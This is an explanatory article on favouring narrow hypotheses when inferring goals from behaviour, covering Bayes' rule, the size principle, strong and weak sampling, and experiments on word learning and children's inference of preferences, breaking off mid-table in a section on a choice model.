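# Favouring narrow hypotheses when inferring human goals from observed behaviour

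## What does it mean to favour a narrow hypothesis about a goal?

Goal inference means working out what people want from what they do. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. Engineers also build machines that do it to help people, such as a household robot that watches someone lay a table or a car that learns how its owner likes to take corners. The task is hard because behaviour nearly always fits more than one goal. A woman who takes an apple from a shelf may want an apple in particular, any fruit, something sweet, or anything that costs less than a pound.

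When people learn a new concept from examples, they appear to favour the narrowest reading that fits, and to favour it more strongly as they see more matching examples. It is less clear whether a machine that infers human goals should do the same. The argument that it should comes from probability theory and rests on an easily overlooked assumption about where the examples came from.

### Goals as sets

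A goal hypothesis is a possible account of what a person wants. The simplest way to make one precise is to treat it as the set of all outcomes that would satisfy the person. "She wants apples" becomes the set of all the apples on sale. Of two hypotheses that fit the same behaviour, the narrower is the one that fewer outcomes satisfy, so "apples" is narrower than "fruit". The narrower set doesn't have to be a subset of the broader one. For example, "whatever is on the bottom shelf" could be narrower than "fruit" and still include a bottle of bleach.

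A learner who sees the apple has to divide belief among such sets, and the standard tool for that is Bayes' rule. The rule starts from a prior, which is how plausible each hypothesis is before the data, and a likelihood, which is how probable each hypothesis makes the data. Multiply the two, rescale so that the results for all the hypotheses add up to one, and you have the posterior, the plausibility of each hypothesis after the data. With h for a hypothesis and X for the examples:

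P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

Lake's lecture slides, *Categories and Concepts*, illustrate the rule with a man called John who is coughing. Colds and stomach flu are common, so the prior favours them over emphysema. Colds and emphysema both make people cough, so the likelihood favours them over stomach flu. Only a cold has both a high prior and a high likelihood, so it has the highest posterior.

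### The size principle

For goals, the likelihood depends on how the examples came about. Suppose they come from inside the true set: whatever the woman in the shop wants, she picks from among the things that would satisfy her. Psychologists call this assumption strong sampling. In its simplest version she picks at random, every member of the set is equally likely, and no pick affects the next. If the set has |h| members, the chance of her taking any particular one is 1/|h|. The chance of a particular run of n picks is 1/|h| multiplied by itself n times:

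P(X | h) = (1/|h|)^n if every example belongs to h, and 0 otherwise

When two hypotheses both fit the examples, each example is more probable under the smaller set, by a factor equal to the larger set's size divided by the smaller's. Over n examples, this factor is raised to the nth power. This is the size principle. It means that each fitting example is evidence for the smaller set over the larger, but it doesn't imply that small sets are more likely in general.

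For example, a shop stocks 100 items, including 20 fruit, 5 of which are apples. An assistant watches a customer and considers only two hypotheses about what the customer wants, "fruit" and "apples". Most people who come to the fruit shelf will take any fruit, so "fruit" starts out ten times as plausible. The customer takes an apple. The chance of taking that particular apple was 1 in 5 under "apples" and 1 in 20 under "fruit", so the likelihood favours "apples" by a factor of 4. "Fruit" still leads by 2.5 to 1. After a second apple, the factor is 16 and "apples" leads by 1.6 to 1. After a third, the factor is 4^3 = 64 and "apples" leads by 6.4 to 1.

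| Apples taken | Likelihood ratio for "apples" | Odds | Posterior of "fruit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 to 1 for "fruit" | 90.9% |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 to 1 for "fruit" | 71.4% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6 to 1 for "apples" | 38.5% |
| 3 | 64 | 6.4 to 1 for "apples" | 13.5% |
| 4 | 256 | 25.6 to 1 for "apples" | 3.8% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 102.4 to 1 for "apples" | 1.0% |

A customer who would be happy with any fruit, and who picks at random, takes three apples in a row only once in 64 tries. Such a run is a suspicious coincidence under the broad hypothesis but not under the narrow one. *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of an online tutorial on probabilistic models, explains this as implicit negative evidence. Nobody told the assistant that the customer dislikes pears, but the absence of pears and plums is evidence against "fruit", because a customer who wanted any fruit would probably have picked some by now.

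The effect can be very large. *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006) describes a guessing game in which a player sees the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 and has to guess the rule that produced them. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only 6 powers of two, so the four examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by almost 5,000 to 1. This ratio grows exponentially with the number of examples, so it soon outweighs a prior against the narrow hypothesis. The number of examples needed is the logarithm of the prior odds against the narrow hypothesis divided by the logarithm of the size ratio. In the shop this comes to 1.7, which is why the narrow hypothesis becomes the more probable one at the second apple. If "fruit" had started out a thousand times as plausible instead of ten times, the change would have come at the fifth apple, only three apples later.

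These figures depend on two details of the set-up, which anyone applying the principle to real behaviour has to settle. The first is whether the customer can pick the same item twice, as the formula assumes. If each item leaves the shelf when she takes it, the ratio after three apples is 114 instead of 64, because apples run out faster than fruit as a whole. The second, which matters much more, is what counts as one item. The example counts product lines: five kinds of apple among twenty kinds of fruit. Suppose the assistant instead counts individual pieces, and the shelf holds 500 apples and 200 pieces of other fruit. "Fruit" is now only 1.4 times the size of "apples". After three apples the likelihood ratio is about 2.7, and "fruit" still leads by more than 3.6 to 1, even though the customer has done exactly the same thing. The size of a goal therefore depends on how we choose to divide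 the possible outcomes and how likely we take each one to be. The right division is obvious for a number game, but not for what a person wants from a day or from a household robot.

### When the examples carry no such information

In another version of the story, the assistant picks items at random from the whole shop, and the customer nods or shakes her head at each one. By luck the first three items are apples, and she nods at all three. He was equally likely to pick those items whatever she wanted, and her nods fit both "apples" and "fruit". This is weak sampling, in which the examples arise independently of the goal and so can only rule hypotheses in or out. Every hypothesis that fits gets the same likelihood, conventionally 1, so the odds stay at 10 to 1 for "fruit" however many apples she nods at.

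Navarro, Dry and Lee contrast weak and strong sampling in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, and also study mixtures of the two. Under weak sampling, an observation that fits two hypotheses leaves the odds between them unchanged. Under strong sampling, it multiplies those odds by the ratio of the hypotheses' sizes. Murphy remarks of the number game that four powers of two in a row would still be surprising under weak sampling, but the surprise would be about whatever generated the numbers, not the rule that labelled them.

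Murphy also objects that a learner who assumes weak sampling, and who sees only positive examples, never settles on the true concept, however many examples it sees. Suppose it has seen 16, 8, 2 and 64, and believes equally in "powers of two", "even numbers" and "numbers below 100". It gives the number 88 a two-thirds chance of belonging, and further examples that fit all three hypotheses would not change this. This is a real drawback, but it does not show that strong sampling is the right assumption. If the examples really did arise independently of the goal, a learner has no grounds for favouring narrower hypotheses with each new positive example. It needs a negative example instead. If the person shakes their head at a pear, for instance, the learner can immediately choose "apples" over "fruit".

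### Where the idea came from

Work on this question began with weak sampling and later moved to strong sampling. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard asked how an animal that has met one stimulus with some consequence, such as a berry that is good to eat, should treat other stimuli. In his answer, as restated in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990), the learner assumes that the stimulus lies in a "consequential" region whose location, size and shape are unknown. The nearer a new stimulus is to the old one, the more of the possible regions contain both, so willingness to generalise falls smoothly with distance.

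The size principle comes from Joshua Tenenbaum's 1999 paper *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*. Tenenbaum kept Shepard's idea of averaging over possible regions but changed the likelihood. Shepard's version, which Tenenbaum calls "weak Bayes", gives every fitting region a likelihood of 1. Tenenbaum assumed instead that the examples are a random sample from the concept, which gives the factor of 1/|h| per example. He notes that Stephen Muggleton, who worked on logic programming, had independently proposed similar principles for learning grammars from positive examples. In 2001 Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths set out the general theory. Navarro and colleagues credit them with extending Shepard's analysis to several examples at once, and to things with no natural layout in space, which include most goals.

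These papers are about healthy hormone levels, number rules and the meanings of words, not goals. Their mathematics applies unchanged to goals if a goal is a set of outcomes and the observed behaviour is a sample from that set, but both conditions are open to challenge.

### Believing in more than one goal at a time

After three apples, the assistant can use hypothesis averaging to estimate whether the customer would also like a pear. This means weighting the prediction of every hypothesis by its posterior, rather than treating the most probable one, "apples", as certain. He adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses whose sets contain a pear. Only the "fruit" hypothesis qualifies, and its posterior is 10/(10 + 64), so there is about a 13.5% chance that the customer would also like a pear.

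The difference between averaging over hypotheses and acting on the most plausible one matters most when evidence is thin. An assistant who acts on the most plausible hypothesis is sure after one apple that a pear will do, and sure after two that it will not. With averaging, he puts the probability that a pear will do at 71% after one apple, 38% after two and 13.5% after three, which better reflects what he has learned.

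An older and cruder rule, which Tenenbaum calls MIN, also drops the prior. The rule is to choose the smallest set that contains all the examples and generalise no further. After one apple, the inferred goal would be "apples". Tenenbaum judges MIN "extremely conservative" with few examples, though it reaches the right answer in the long run. Murphy points out that, oddly, MIN starts narrow and its predictions can only widen or stay the same as examples come in, because the set must cover each new one. By contrast, an averaging learner starts broad and narrows as similar examples accumulate. "Favouring the narrow hypothesis" can therefore describe two policies whose predictions move in opposite directions, and an argument for averaging does not justify MIN. The size principle supports giving narrow goals more weight, but not ignoring the rest.

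How fast the averaged prediction narrows depends on which other hypotheses are considered. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, explains that belief converges quickly when the smallest fitting set is much smaller than its nearest rival, as "powers of two" is, and slowly when many sets of similar size overlap. If the shop example includes a third hypothesis, "apples or pears", which covers 8 items and is exactly as plausible at the start as "apples", the chance that a pear would please the customer after three apples rises from 13.5% to about 29%. The customer's behaviour is the same and the new hypothesis started out unlikely, but it gains weight because its set is not much larger than "apples". A precise-looking posterior over two goals can therefore be badly off if a plausible intermediate goal is missing from the list.

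Some goals concern quantities, and there the same reasoning gives a smooth curve. Suppose a resident has a comfortable range of room temperatures, with unknown ends, and sets the thermostat several times within it. The hypotheses are intervals, and size is length. Tenenbaum derived what follows for a learner with no idea in advance of where the range lies or how wide it is. In one dimension, if n settings span a range r, the probability that a temperature a distance d outside that range is also acceptable is

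(1 / (1 + d/r))^(n − 1)

If three settings span 19 to 21 degrees, the chance that 23 degrees is also fine is 25%. With six settings over the same span, it falls to about 3%. With three settings spanning 17 to 21 degrees, it is 44%. The inferred range narrows with more examples and widens with more varied ones, and both effects follow from the calculation without separate rules.

### Narrow is not the same as simple

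Favouring narrow hypotheses differs from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, if "simple" means short to state. "Anything in the shop" is about as short as a description of a goal can be, but it covers all 100 items. "Apples, but not the Bramleys" takes longer to say than "apples" and covers one item fewer, so a preference for small sets favours it, while a preference for short descriptions favours "apples".

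The standard illustration is Murphy's number game. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the rule with the highest likelihood is "powers of two except 32", because it has five members and "powers of two" has six. Hardly anyone would guess it. The size principle cannot explain this, but the prior can, because it gives such a contrived rule very little plausibility to start with. The same applies to the Bramleys. Three apples of other kinds favour "apples, but not the Bramleys" over "apples" by a factor of (5/4)^3, or just under 2. If the contrived goal started out a hundred times less plausible, it is still far behind. It would take 21 apples without a Bramley to overtake "apples", and by then a sensible observer might well suspect that the customer dislikes Bramleys.

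The sources use the word "razor" in different senses. Murphy calls the size principle a form of Ockham's razor, but describes the prior's preference for compact rules as "orthogonal" to it. The tutorial chapter *Occam's Razor* resolves this by distinguishing two measures of complexity. The syntactic measure is the length of a description, or the number of adjustable parameters. The semantic measure is flexibility, meaning how many different sets of observations a hypothesis could have produced. A flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible observations, so it assigns less to those that occurred. "Anything in the shop" is the most complex goal available by the semantic measure, and the size principle is a special case of what statisticians call the Bayesian Occam's razor. The size principle is different from a razor based on the syntactic measure.

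The label matters less than the fact that the preference comes from the likelihood. It appears even if the prior does not penalise broad goals. A cautious designer could also build a preference for narrow goals into the prior, but that bias would be at full strength before the first example, would not grow with later ones, and would be present whether or not the examples were drawn from within the goal. The size principle has no effect before the first example, grows stronger with each further one, and disappears under weak sampling.

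### From sets to reward functions

A set sorts outcomes into those that satisfy the goal and those that do not. Most research on machines that learn from people uses a more detailed description called a reward function, which gives each state, action or course of behaviour a number for how good it is. A goal in the shop is a special case where every satisfying item scores 1 and every other item scores 0. In reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that earns a high reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine starts with demonstrations, which are recorded courses of behaviour, and infers a reward function that the person was pursuing, perhaps imperfectly. The Bayesian version follows the same steps as the shop example. It lists candidate reward functions, gives each a prior, works out how probable each one makes the demonstrations, and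 computes the posterior. Only the likelihood changes, because it now needs a model of how a person with a given reward function would behave instead of a random draw from a set.

Numbers can represent preferences that a set cannot. A customer may like apples best but still be happy with any other fruit. Suppose she takes an apple half the time. The probability of three apples in a row is then 1/8, compared with 1/64 under plain "fruit", so the run is much weaker evidence against "fruit, preferably apples". An observer who knows only the two sets cannot represent this customer, and will grow increasingly confident that she wants only apples.

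Paul Christiano, who writes on AI safety, uses the term "narrow value learning" in *ambitious vs narrow value learning* to mean learning a person's limited or instrumental aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday, rather than everything the person ultimately values. That sense of "narrow" is unrelated to the one used here.

Reward functions also make the basic difficulty of goal inference worse. A reward function that gives every outcome the same number fits any behaviour, since no other action would have had a higher reward. So a machine that only checks which reward functions fit the demonstrations can never rule out that the person does not care about the outcome. In the shop, this is the hypothesis "anything will do", with all 100 items in its set. Three apples have a probability of one in a million under this hypothesis and one in 125 under "apples", a ratio of 8,000 to 1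 in favour of "apples".

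## Do people learn narrower concepts as matching examples pile up?

The size principle describes how a learner should reason if examples come at random from the true set. Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way, mostly with shapes and invented words rather than goals. The results are more consistent about the direction of the effect than about its size or cause.

### Dots in a rectangle

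Tenenbaum tested this on six people. He asked them to suppose that healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol each lie between some minimum and some maximum, so that "healthy" is a rectangle on a chart of the two. On each trial, they saw dots on a blank screen, which Tenenbaum told them were random examples from an unknown rectangle, and clicked to show where they thought its edges were. There were 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 or 50 dots. The dots spanned between a quarter of a unit and 8 units in each direction, in a window 24 units wide. Each person completed all 216 combinations of dot count, horizontal span and vertical span.

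On average, the subjects drew rectangles that extended past the outermost dots. This margin grew as the dots spread out and shrank as their number rose, and the spread mattered much less when there were many dots. The thermostat formula predicts the same pattern. If a subject draws the edge where the chance of belonging falls to one half, the formula gives a margin equal to the full span of the dots when there are two dots, 41% of the span when there are three, 15% when there are six, and 1.4% when there are fifty.

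People departed from that formula only when there were few dots. Their margin then did not keep growing in proportion to the spread, which Tenenbaum attributes to the fixed size of the screen. The model fitted the averages closely after he added a prior with an expected rectangle width of about 5 units. The rival models fitted poorly. The MIN rule predicts no margin, and weak sampling predicts the same margin whatever the number or spread of the dots.

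Six people is a small sample, even at 216 judgements each, and Tenenbaum fitted their average judgements rather than each person's. A bigger limitation is that he told them the dots were random draws from the rectangle, which is the size principle's main assumption. The experiment therefore shows that people come close to the size principle when they are told this, but not that they assume it unprompted.

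People who played Tenenbaum's number game were also sensitive to what the examples had in common. After seeing only 16, they thought many sorts of numbers might fit the concept. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted powers of two and little else, and after 16, 23, 19 and 20, they favoured numbers close to those four.

### Three Dalmatians called "fep"

The best-known evidence comes from word learning. A child who hears a Dalmatian called a "fep" can't tell whether the word means Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Psychologists call the middle level, "dog", the basic level because people use it by default. They call narrower categories subordinate and wider ones superordinate.

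In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum asked adults and children aged about three and a half to five to help a puppet who speaks another language. Participants saw one or three labelled examples and then picked out "the other feps" from 24 animals, vegetables and vehicles. For each of these three categories, there were two subordinate matches (more Dalmatians, say), two basic-level matches (other breeds of dog) and four superordinate matches (other animals).

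*Learning Words in Space and Time* (Spencer et al., 2011) tabulates Xu and Tenenbaum's results. Adults extended the word to 76% of the basic-level matches after one example, but to only 9% after three subordinate examples, such as three Dalmatians. For children the figures were 40% and 6%. In both cases, nearly everyone still chose the other Dalmatians.

This result shows that people do more than eliminate the meanings that the examples contradict, because three Dalmatians eliminate no more meanings than one does. How much people narrow a word's meaning also depends on how varied the examples are. When the three examples were different breeds of dog, adults extended the word to 91% of the basic-level matches, and when they were three different kinds of animal, adults extended it to 87% of the superordinate matches.

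Xu and Tenenbaum explained the narrowing with the size principle, so their model needed a way to measure the size of a word's possible meanings. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015) explain in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* that the model starts from adults' ratings of how alike each pair of items is. It groups the most similar items first, then merges the groups until they form a tree. Each group is a possible meaning, and its size is measured by the average dissimilarity of its items, not by how many such objects exist in the world. Fifteen toys can form more than 30,000 sets, but the model includes only 12 as possible meanings. In a worked example, the model's probability that "fep" covers a terrier falls from 71% after one Labrador to 12% after three.

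Those figures are close to what adults did. But the model has an adjustable multiplier that favours basic-level meanings, and Xu and Tenenbaum set it to the value that fitted best. A good fit therefore supports the similarity ratings, multiplier and size principle together, and is weaker evidence for the exponent in particular.

### A rival explanation from attention and memory

Spencer and colleagues thought that ordinary attention, memory and comparison might produce the same narrowing, without anyone working out how improbable the examples would be under a broader meaning. Seeing three Dalmatians side by side encourages the viewer to compare them closely. The viewer notices small features that they share, remembers those features, and then rejects dogs that lack them. With only one Dalmatian, the viewer has nothing to compare it with and keeps a vaguer impression that many dogs match.

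The two explanations make different predictions when the examples appear one at a time. The size principle in its basic form does not depend on timing, but an account based on comparison predicts a weaker effect. Spencer and colleagues tested this on 58 adults in three experiments. With the examples side by side, they replicated the original result, as people extended the word to 48% of basic-level matches after one example and 11% after three. In the second experiment, each example appeared for one second and then vanished. The effect reversed, with people extending the word to 31% of basic-level matches after one example and 53% after three. In the third, the experimenters showed six examples in turn at a single spot on the screen, and people extended the word to 52% of basic-level matches, compared with 40% after one example.

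The six-example test challenges the size principle most directly, because under that principle doubling the number of examples should have made the narrowing far stronger. The comparison account explains why narrowing might disappear when comparison is hard, but it less easily explains why three examples in sequence should lead to broader use than one. Spencer and colleagues concede that it also gives no simple explanation of why the effect depends on who chooses the examples.

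### The order of the trials

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the two groups' procedures differed in more than timing. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults saw the one-example trials first, whereas the three-example trials came first in Spencer's sequential experiments. The studies also differed in how they grouped the trials and whether they reused an invented word for one and three examples. Lewis and Frank covered many of the combinations in 12 experiments with 50 online participants each, and registered the plans for ten of the experiments in advance.

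They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Here a positive value means that people used the word more narrowly after three examples than after one.

| How the examples appeared | One-example trials first | Three-example trials first |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 1.27, 1.20, 1.10 | 0.02, −0.02, −0.04 |
| In sequence | 1.43, 1.24, 1.27 | −0.43, −0.30, −0.18 |

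The 1.27 and 1.20 in the top row come from exact replications of Xu and Tenenbaum's procedure, and the −0.43 from an exact replication of Spencer's, so both groups' findings replicated. When Lewis and Frank pooled their experiments with the earlier ones, for a total of 19, trial order changed the effect by 1.44 standard deviations. Timing changed it by 0.16, which was not statistically significant, and neither the words nor the grouping of trials made a reliable difference.

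Their explanation is that participants carry examples over from earlier trials. Someone who has just seen three green peppers may take the next one as a fourth example and choose narrowly on the "one-example" trial too, leaving no difference between one and three examples to measure. A hint of this appeared in Spencer's own supplementary experiments, which showed the examples together but put the three-example trials first. The gap between one and three examples shrank from 38 percentage points to 8 in one experiment and 4 in the other, almost entirely because people chose more narrowly after a single example.

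This explanation has two weak points. First, if people count the lone pepper as a fourth example, it should matter whether it has the same name as the first three, but it made no difference. Lewis and Frank suggest that participants paid little attention to the names, which the task never tested. Second, a fourth example should narrow the meaning slightly further and produce a small reversal whether the examples appear together or in turn, but the reversal appeared only with sequential examples. Lewis and Frank's "highly speculative" explanation is that sequences are harder to follow and leave people less certain.

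Giving each person a single trial removes any effect of trial order. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves did this with 411 people and new categories (dogs, fish, flowers and birds) in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation*, an undated and unpublished report. People used the word more narrowly after three examples than after one, and showing the three together or in sequence made no significant difference. This is strong evidence that trial order does not cause the narrowing.

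Another 100 people saw the same picture three times, and they chose about as narrowly as people who saw three different animals. If they realised that they were looking at one animal, this is hard to explain with the size principle, because seeing the same dog again is not another draw from the set of feps and should add no evidence. They may have assumed that there were three very similar dogs, or repetition may have helped them remember the details, which would fit the attention account.

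### Work since 2021

More recent papers again find that timing matters, but they don't claim that it explains the whole effect. *Word learning as category formation* (Caplan, 2025) reanalysed data from Lewis and Frank, who had asked whether timing changes the effect of the number of examples. Caplan also asked whether timing has an effect of its own, and found that people used a word more broadly when its examples appeared in sequence.

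The most informative part of this reanalysis covers only the first block of trials, before earlier examples could influence the answers. In that block, both the number of examples and their timing mattered, but the coefficient for number was about four and a half times as large, and there was no sign that either changed the effect of the other. In the second block neither mattered, because by then people tended to answer narrowly whatever they saw. The effect sizes above 1 in the table therefore call for some caution, because the three-example trials in those experiments came second, when people might have answered narrowly anyway. The first-block comparison avoids this problem and still shows a large effect of number.

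Caplan also built a model that learns narrower word meanings without comparing the sizes of hypotheses. It stores the features of an object, such as spots or four legs, and gives more weight to the more noticeable ones. When several examples appear together, the weights of their shared features add up. Spots that get little weight from one Dalmatian then become part of the word's meaning, so the word excludes poodles. When examples appear one at a time, the model forms a meaning from the first and keeps it as long as later examples fit. In all 1,024 settings Caplan tried, the model reproduced both the narrower meanings when examples appear together and the broader ones when they appear one at a time.

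The model shows that narrowing alone is poor evidence that people compute likelihoods, but it fits poorly with results from examples shown in sequence. If later examples leave the first meaning unchanged, three examples in sequence should have about the same effect as one. But Caplan's own regression showed no dependence on timing, and Goldberg and colleagues also found narrowing with sequential examples.

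*Learning Words in Space and Time: Contrasting Models of the Suspicious Coincidence Effect* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2021) simulated the task with a model of interacting populations of neurons, in which objects that are close in space, time and appearance affect one another's representations. The model fitted Spencer's three experiments better than a Bayesian model that could switch between strong and weak sampling. This result has a similar problem, because the trials with several examples always came first in Spencer's sequential experiments. A good fit to those data therefore can't separate the effects of timing and order.

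### Children who know more narrow less

Another difficulty is that narrowing should depend on what learners already know. To see three Labradors as a suspicious coincidence, a child must consider both "Labrador" and "dog" as possible meanings, so children who know more categories should narrow more. Jenkins and colleagues (2015) gave the Bayesian model the categories that parents said their child knew, and it predicted this pattern. The correlation between a child's category knowledge and the predicted effect was about 0.82.

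Children who knew fewer categories narrowed a word's meaning when they saw three examples instead of one, but children who knew more did not. The researchers tested 41 children aged three and a half to five, and split them at the median number of categories their parents said they recognised. The lower group extended the word to 26% of basic-level matches after one example and to none after three. The higher group showed no difference. In a second experiment, the researchers tied ribbons to two of the three toys, in case children hadn't noticed that they were separate objects. The lower group's extensions still fell, from 26% to 6%. The higher group's rose from 25% to 35%, but the rise was too small to be statistically reliable.

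Splitting 41 children by both knowledge and condition leaves only about ten in each group, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern appeared twice. The researchers also had other children arrange the toys on a table by similarity, and used those arrangements in the model instead of the adults' ratings. This removed almost two-thirds of the model's error, but the model still predicted narrowing in the knowledgeable children, who didn't narrow. Changing the prior is unlikely to fix this, because the preference for small sets is built into the likelihood. *When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (Jenkins, Smith and colleagues, 2011) had already reported the same link with knowledge. It also reported that repeatedly stressing the new word removed the effect in all the children.

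Adults know more categories than any of these children, yet they do narrow a word's meaning as matching examples pile up. Jenkins and colleagues therefore propose that the effect follows a U-shaped course, fading as knowledge grows and later returning. They did not follow any child over time, and knowledge was unrelated to age in their sample, so the U shape is a conjecture. The safer conclusion is that something besides the size principle determines how broadly a child uses a new word.

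### When examples are spread over separate occasions

Most of these experiments show all the examples within seconds, but in ordinary life a child may hear "Dalmatian" in the park one week and at a friend's house the next. Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell (2017), in *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, had adults meet each new word across a series of separate situations. After three Dalmatians, the adults mostly still assumed that the word meant "dog", and five Dalmatians did not narrow the meaning further. Wang and Trueswell (2019), in *Spotting Dalmatians*, found the same preference in children who had only heard the word used for Dalmatians. Some children reached the narrow meaning when an adult added the hint "It's a kind of dog."

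These results give some support to the view that memory and comparison matter, since a learner has to keep track of a run of Dalmatians to find it suspicious. Wang and Trueswell suggest that learners remember the meaning they guessed rather than the individual examples. A learner who guessed "dog" and forgot the breed would not notice that every example was a Dalmatian. *The acquisition of subordinate nouns as pragmatic inference* (Choe and Papafragou, 2023) treats learning narrow nouns as an inference about what a speaker means, which fits the finding that the hint worked where repetition had not.

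This is a serious limitation for inferring goals, because an observer usually sees someone's choices over days or weeks, mixed in with everything else the person does. That situation is more like these studies than like seeing three Dalmatians in a row.

### Lions, tigers and raccoons

Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, tested the principle without new words. Property induction means judging whether a fact about some things holds for others. Under strong sampling, hearing that lions, tigers and house cats all secrete uric acid crystals makes it less likely that raccoons do than hearing only about house cats, because three cats in a row suggest that only cats have the property. Many people would instead say that three facts support the conclusion about raccoons better than one.

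Fernbach gave 41 university students pairs of arguments like these and asked which was stronger. He told one group that a student had found the facts by opening a book at random pages within the section for that property, which showed only animals that have it. This is strong sampling. He told a second group that the student had picked animals first and then checked them for the property, which is weak sampling. He told the third group nothing about where the facts came from.

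| Group | Preferred one fact | Judged them equal | Preferred three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sampling | 30% | 27% | 43% |
| Weak sampling | 13.5% | 13.5% | 73% |
| No information | 11% | 23% | 66% |

The story significantly shifted people's answers in the direction the size principle predicts. Models based only on the animals' similarity can't explain this, since every group saw the same animals. But even people who knew that the examples were drawn at random from the set chose the answer the size principle predicts less than a third of the time. People who knew nothing about the sampling answered much like the weak-sampling group. Fernbach suggests that applying the size principle takes deliberate effort and that most people rely on a quicker sense of how much evidence there is.

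His groups had only 13 or 14 people each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the contrast with word learning is still informative. People seem to assume that a speaker who holds up three Dalmatians and names them is using the examples to illustrate the word, while most people who read three facts about cats make no such assumption about the facts.

### A tendency or a law?

The weak form of the claim is that people tend to learn narrower concepts as matching examples accumulate. The strong form is the size principle, under which their preference for narrower concepts grows exponentially with the number of examples.

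Most of the word-learning evidence can't test the strong form, because the experiments compare only one example with three. Any process that narrows people's concepts between the first example and the third would fit the results. Studies that used more examples did not find the predicted growth. Spencer's first experiment allows a rough estimate of the shortfall. If we treat its percentages, 48% after one example and 11% after three, as the beliefs of a single learner who is considering only "Dalmatian" and "dog", each extra example divides the odds on "dog" by about 2.8. Six examples should then bring the figure down to about half a percent, but the people who saw six examples in sequence were at 52%. Some of that gap may come from the sequential display, which the law also leaves out.

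The strong form does best in the rectangle task, where the number of examples ranged from 2 to 50 and the model closely matched people's average responses. In that task, people were also told explicitly that the examples were sampled at random, and the size of the set was visible. Even in simple tasks, Navarro and colleagues found that people clearly differ in how they mix strong and weak sampling, and that the mixture shifts with the pattern of the data, so a single exponent can't describe everyone.

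The evidence supports the weak form of the claim, but not the exact quantitative law as a general description of how people learn concepts. People tend to infer a narrower concept when several similar examples arrive close together and seem meant to illustrate one thing. The tendency is large under those conditions, and it does not depend on showing the examples side by side. It weakens or disappears when the examples are spread over separate occasions, or when people have no reason to think the examples were drawn from within the concept. It also weakens or disappears in some children who know more, and no one has established why.

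## Do people infer other people's wants in the same way?

People narrow a word's meaning most readily when the examples seem meant to illustrate it, as when someone holds up three Dalmatians and calls each one a "fep" to teach the word. Someone who takes three apples from a shelf is usually just getting apples, so observers might have less reason to narrow what that person wants. But people who choose things for themselves still choose from among the things they like, which is the core of strong sampling. Most of the experiments on this question involve young children and concern either what somebody likes or what a rule forbids.

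### Five red discs

Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, showed three- and four-year-olds a box of toys and a squirrel puppet. The puppet looked into the box and took out five red discs. The experimenter then put a red disc, a blue plastic flower and a yellow cylinder in front of the child and asked for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time.

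Every child saw the puppet take five identical toys, but the contents of the box varied. When the box held only discs, children chose the disc 0.96 times out of 2 on average. When half the toys were discs and half were flowers, they chose it 1.29 times, and when only 18% were discs, 1.67 times. Random guessing among the three toys would average 0.67.

The reasoning is the same as in the shop. "Likes anything in this box" is the broad goal hypothesis and "likes discs" is the narrow one. A puppet that likes everything and picks at random takes five discs in a row about once in 32 tries from the half-and-half box, but only about once in 5,300 tries from the box with 18% discs. The run is therefore much stronger evidence for the narrow hypothesis when discs are rare. When the box holds only discs, the two hypotheses cover the same toys, so the puppet's picks aren't evidence for one over the other.

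Toddlers respond to the same information. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes a second experiment, in which children of 18 to 24 months watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box. That kind made up either 18% or 82% of the box. The adult played happily with the toys both times, but the toddlers inferred a preference only in the 18% case. This counts against the simpler explanation that children hand over whatever toy they have seen someone enjoy. Kushnir and colleagues conclude that neither choosing consistently nor paying attention to the toys was enough by itself for the toddlers to infer a preference.

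The size of the effect is harder to interpret. An observer who considered only "discs" and "anything", and thought them equally likely at first, would be 97% sure of "discs" after seeing five discs taken from the half-and-half box. The children chose the disc 64.5% of the time in that condition and 83.5% of the time when discs were rare. These choices don't directly measure confidence, since a child may know what Squirrel likes and still hand over their own favourite. Even so, the results support the direction of the size principle's prediction much better than its exact numbers.

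### A model from economics

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, explain these choices with a model that economists use to predict which cars or refrigerators people will buy. It gives each option a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, which plays the same part here as a reward function. If u_i is the utility of option i, the chance that the person chooses it is

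P(i) = exp(u_i) ÷ (the sum of exp(u_j) over all the available options j)

Here exp(u) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power u, so one extra point of utility makes an option about 2.7 times as likely relative to each of the others. The chooser usually takes something good but doesn't always take the best.

An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer utilities from choices. The prior on utilities is a bell curve centred on zero, so mild likes and dislikes are more plausible than extreme ones. The likelihood is the product of the formula's probabilities for the observed choices. The observer then predicts which toy the puppet would like by averaging over the possible utilities.

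The available options matter because they all appear in the sum at the bottom of the formula. The box held 38 toys, according to Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, in *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, an earlier version of the work. With seven discs and 31 flowers, a puppet needs a strong preference to keep picking discs. Putting some example utilities into the formula gives these probabilities for a run of five:

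| Utility of a disc minus utility of a flower | All discs | Half discs | 18% discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no preference) | 100% | 3.1% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 100% | 20.9% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 100% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
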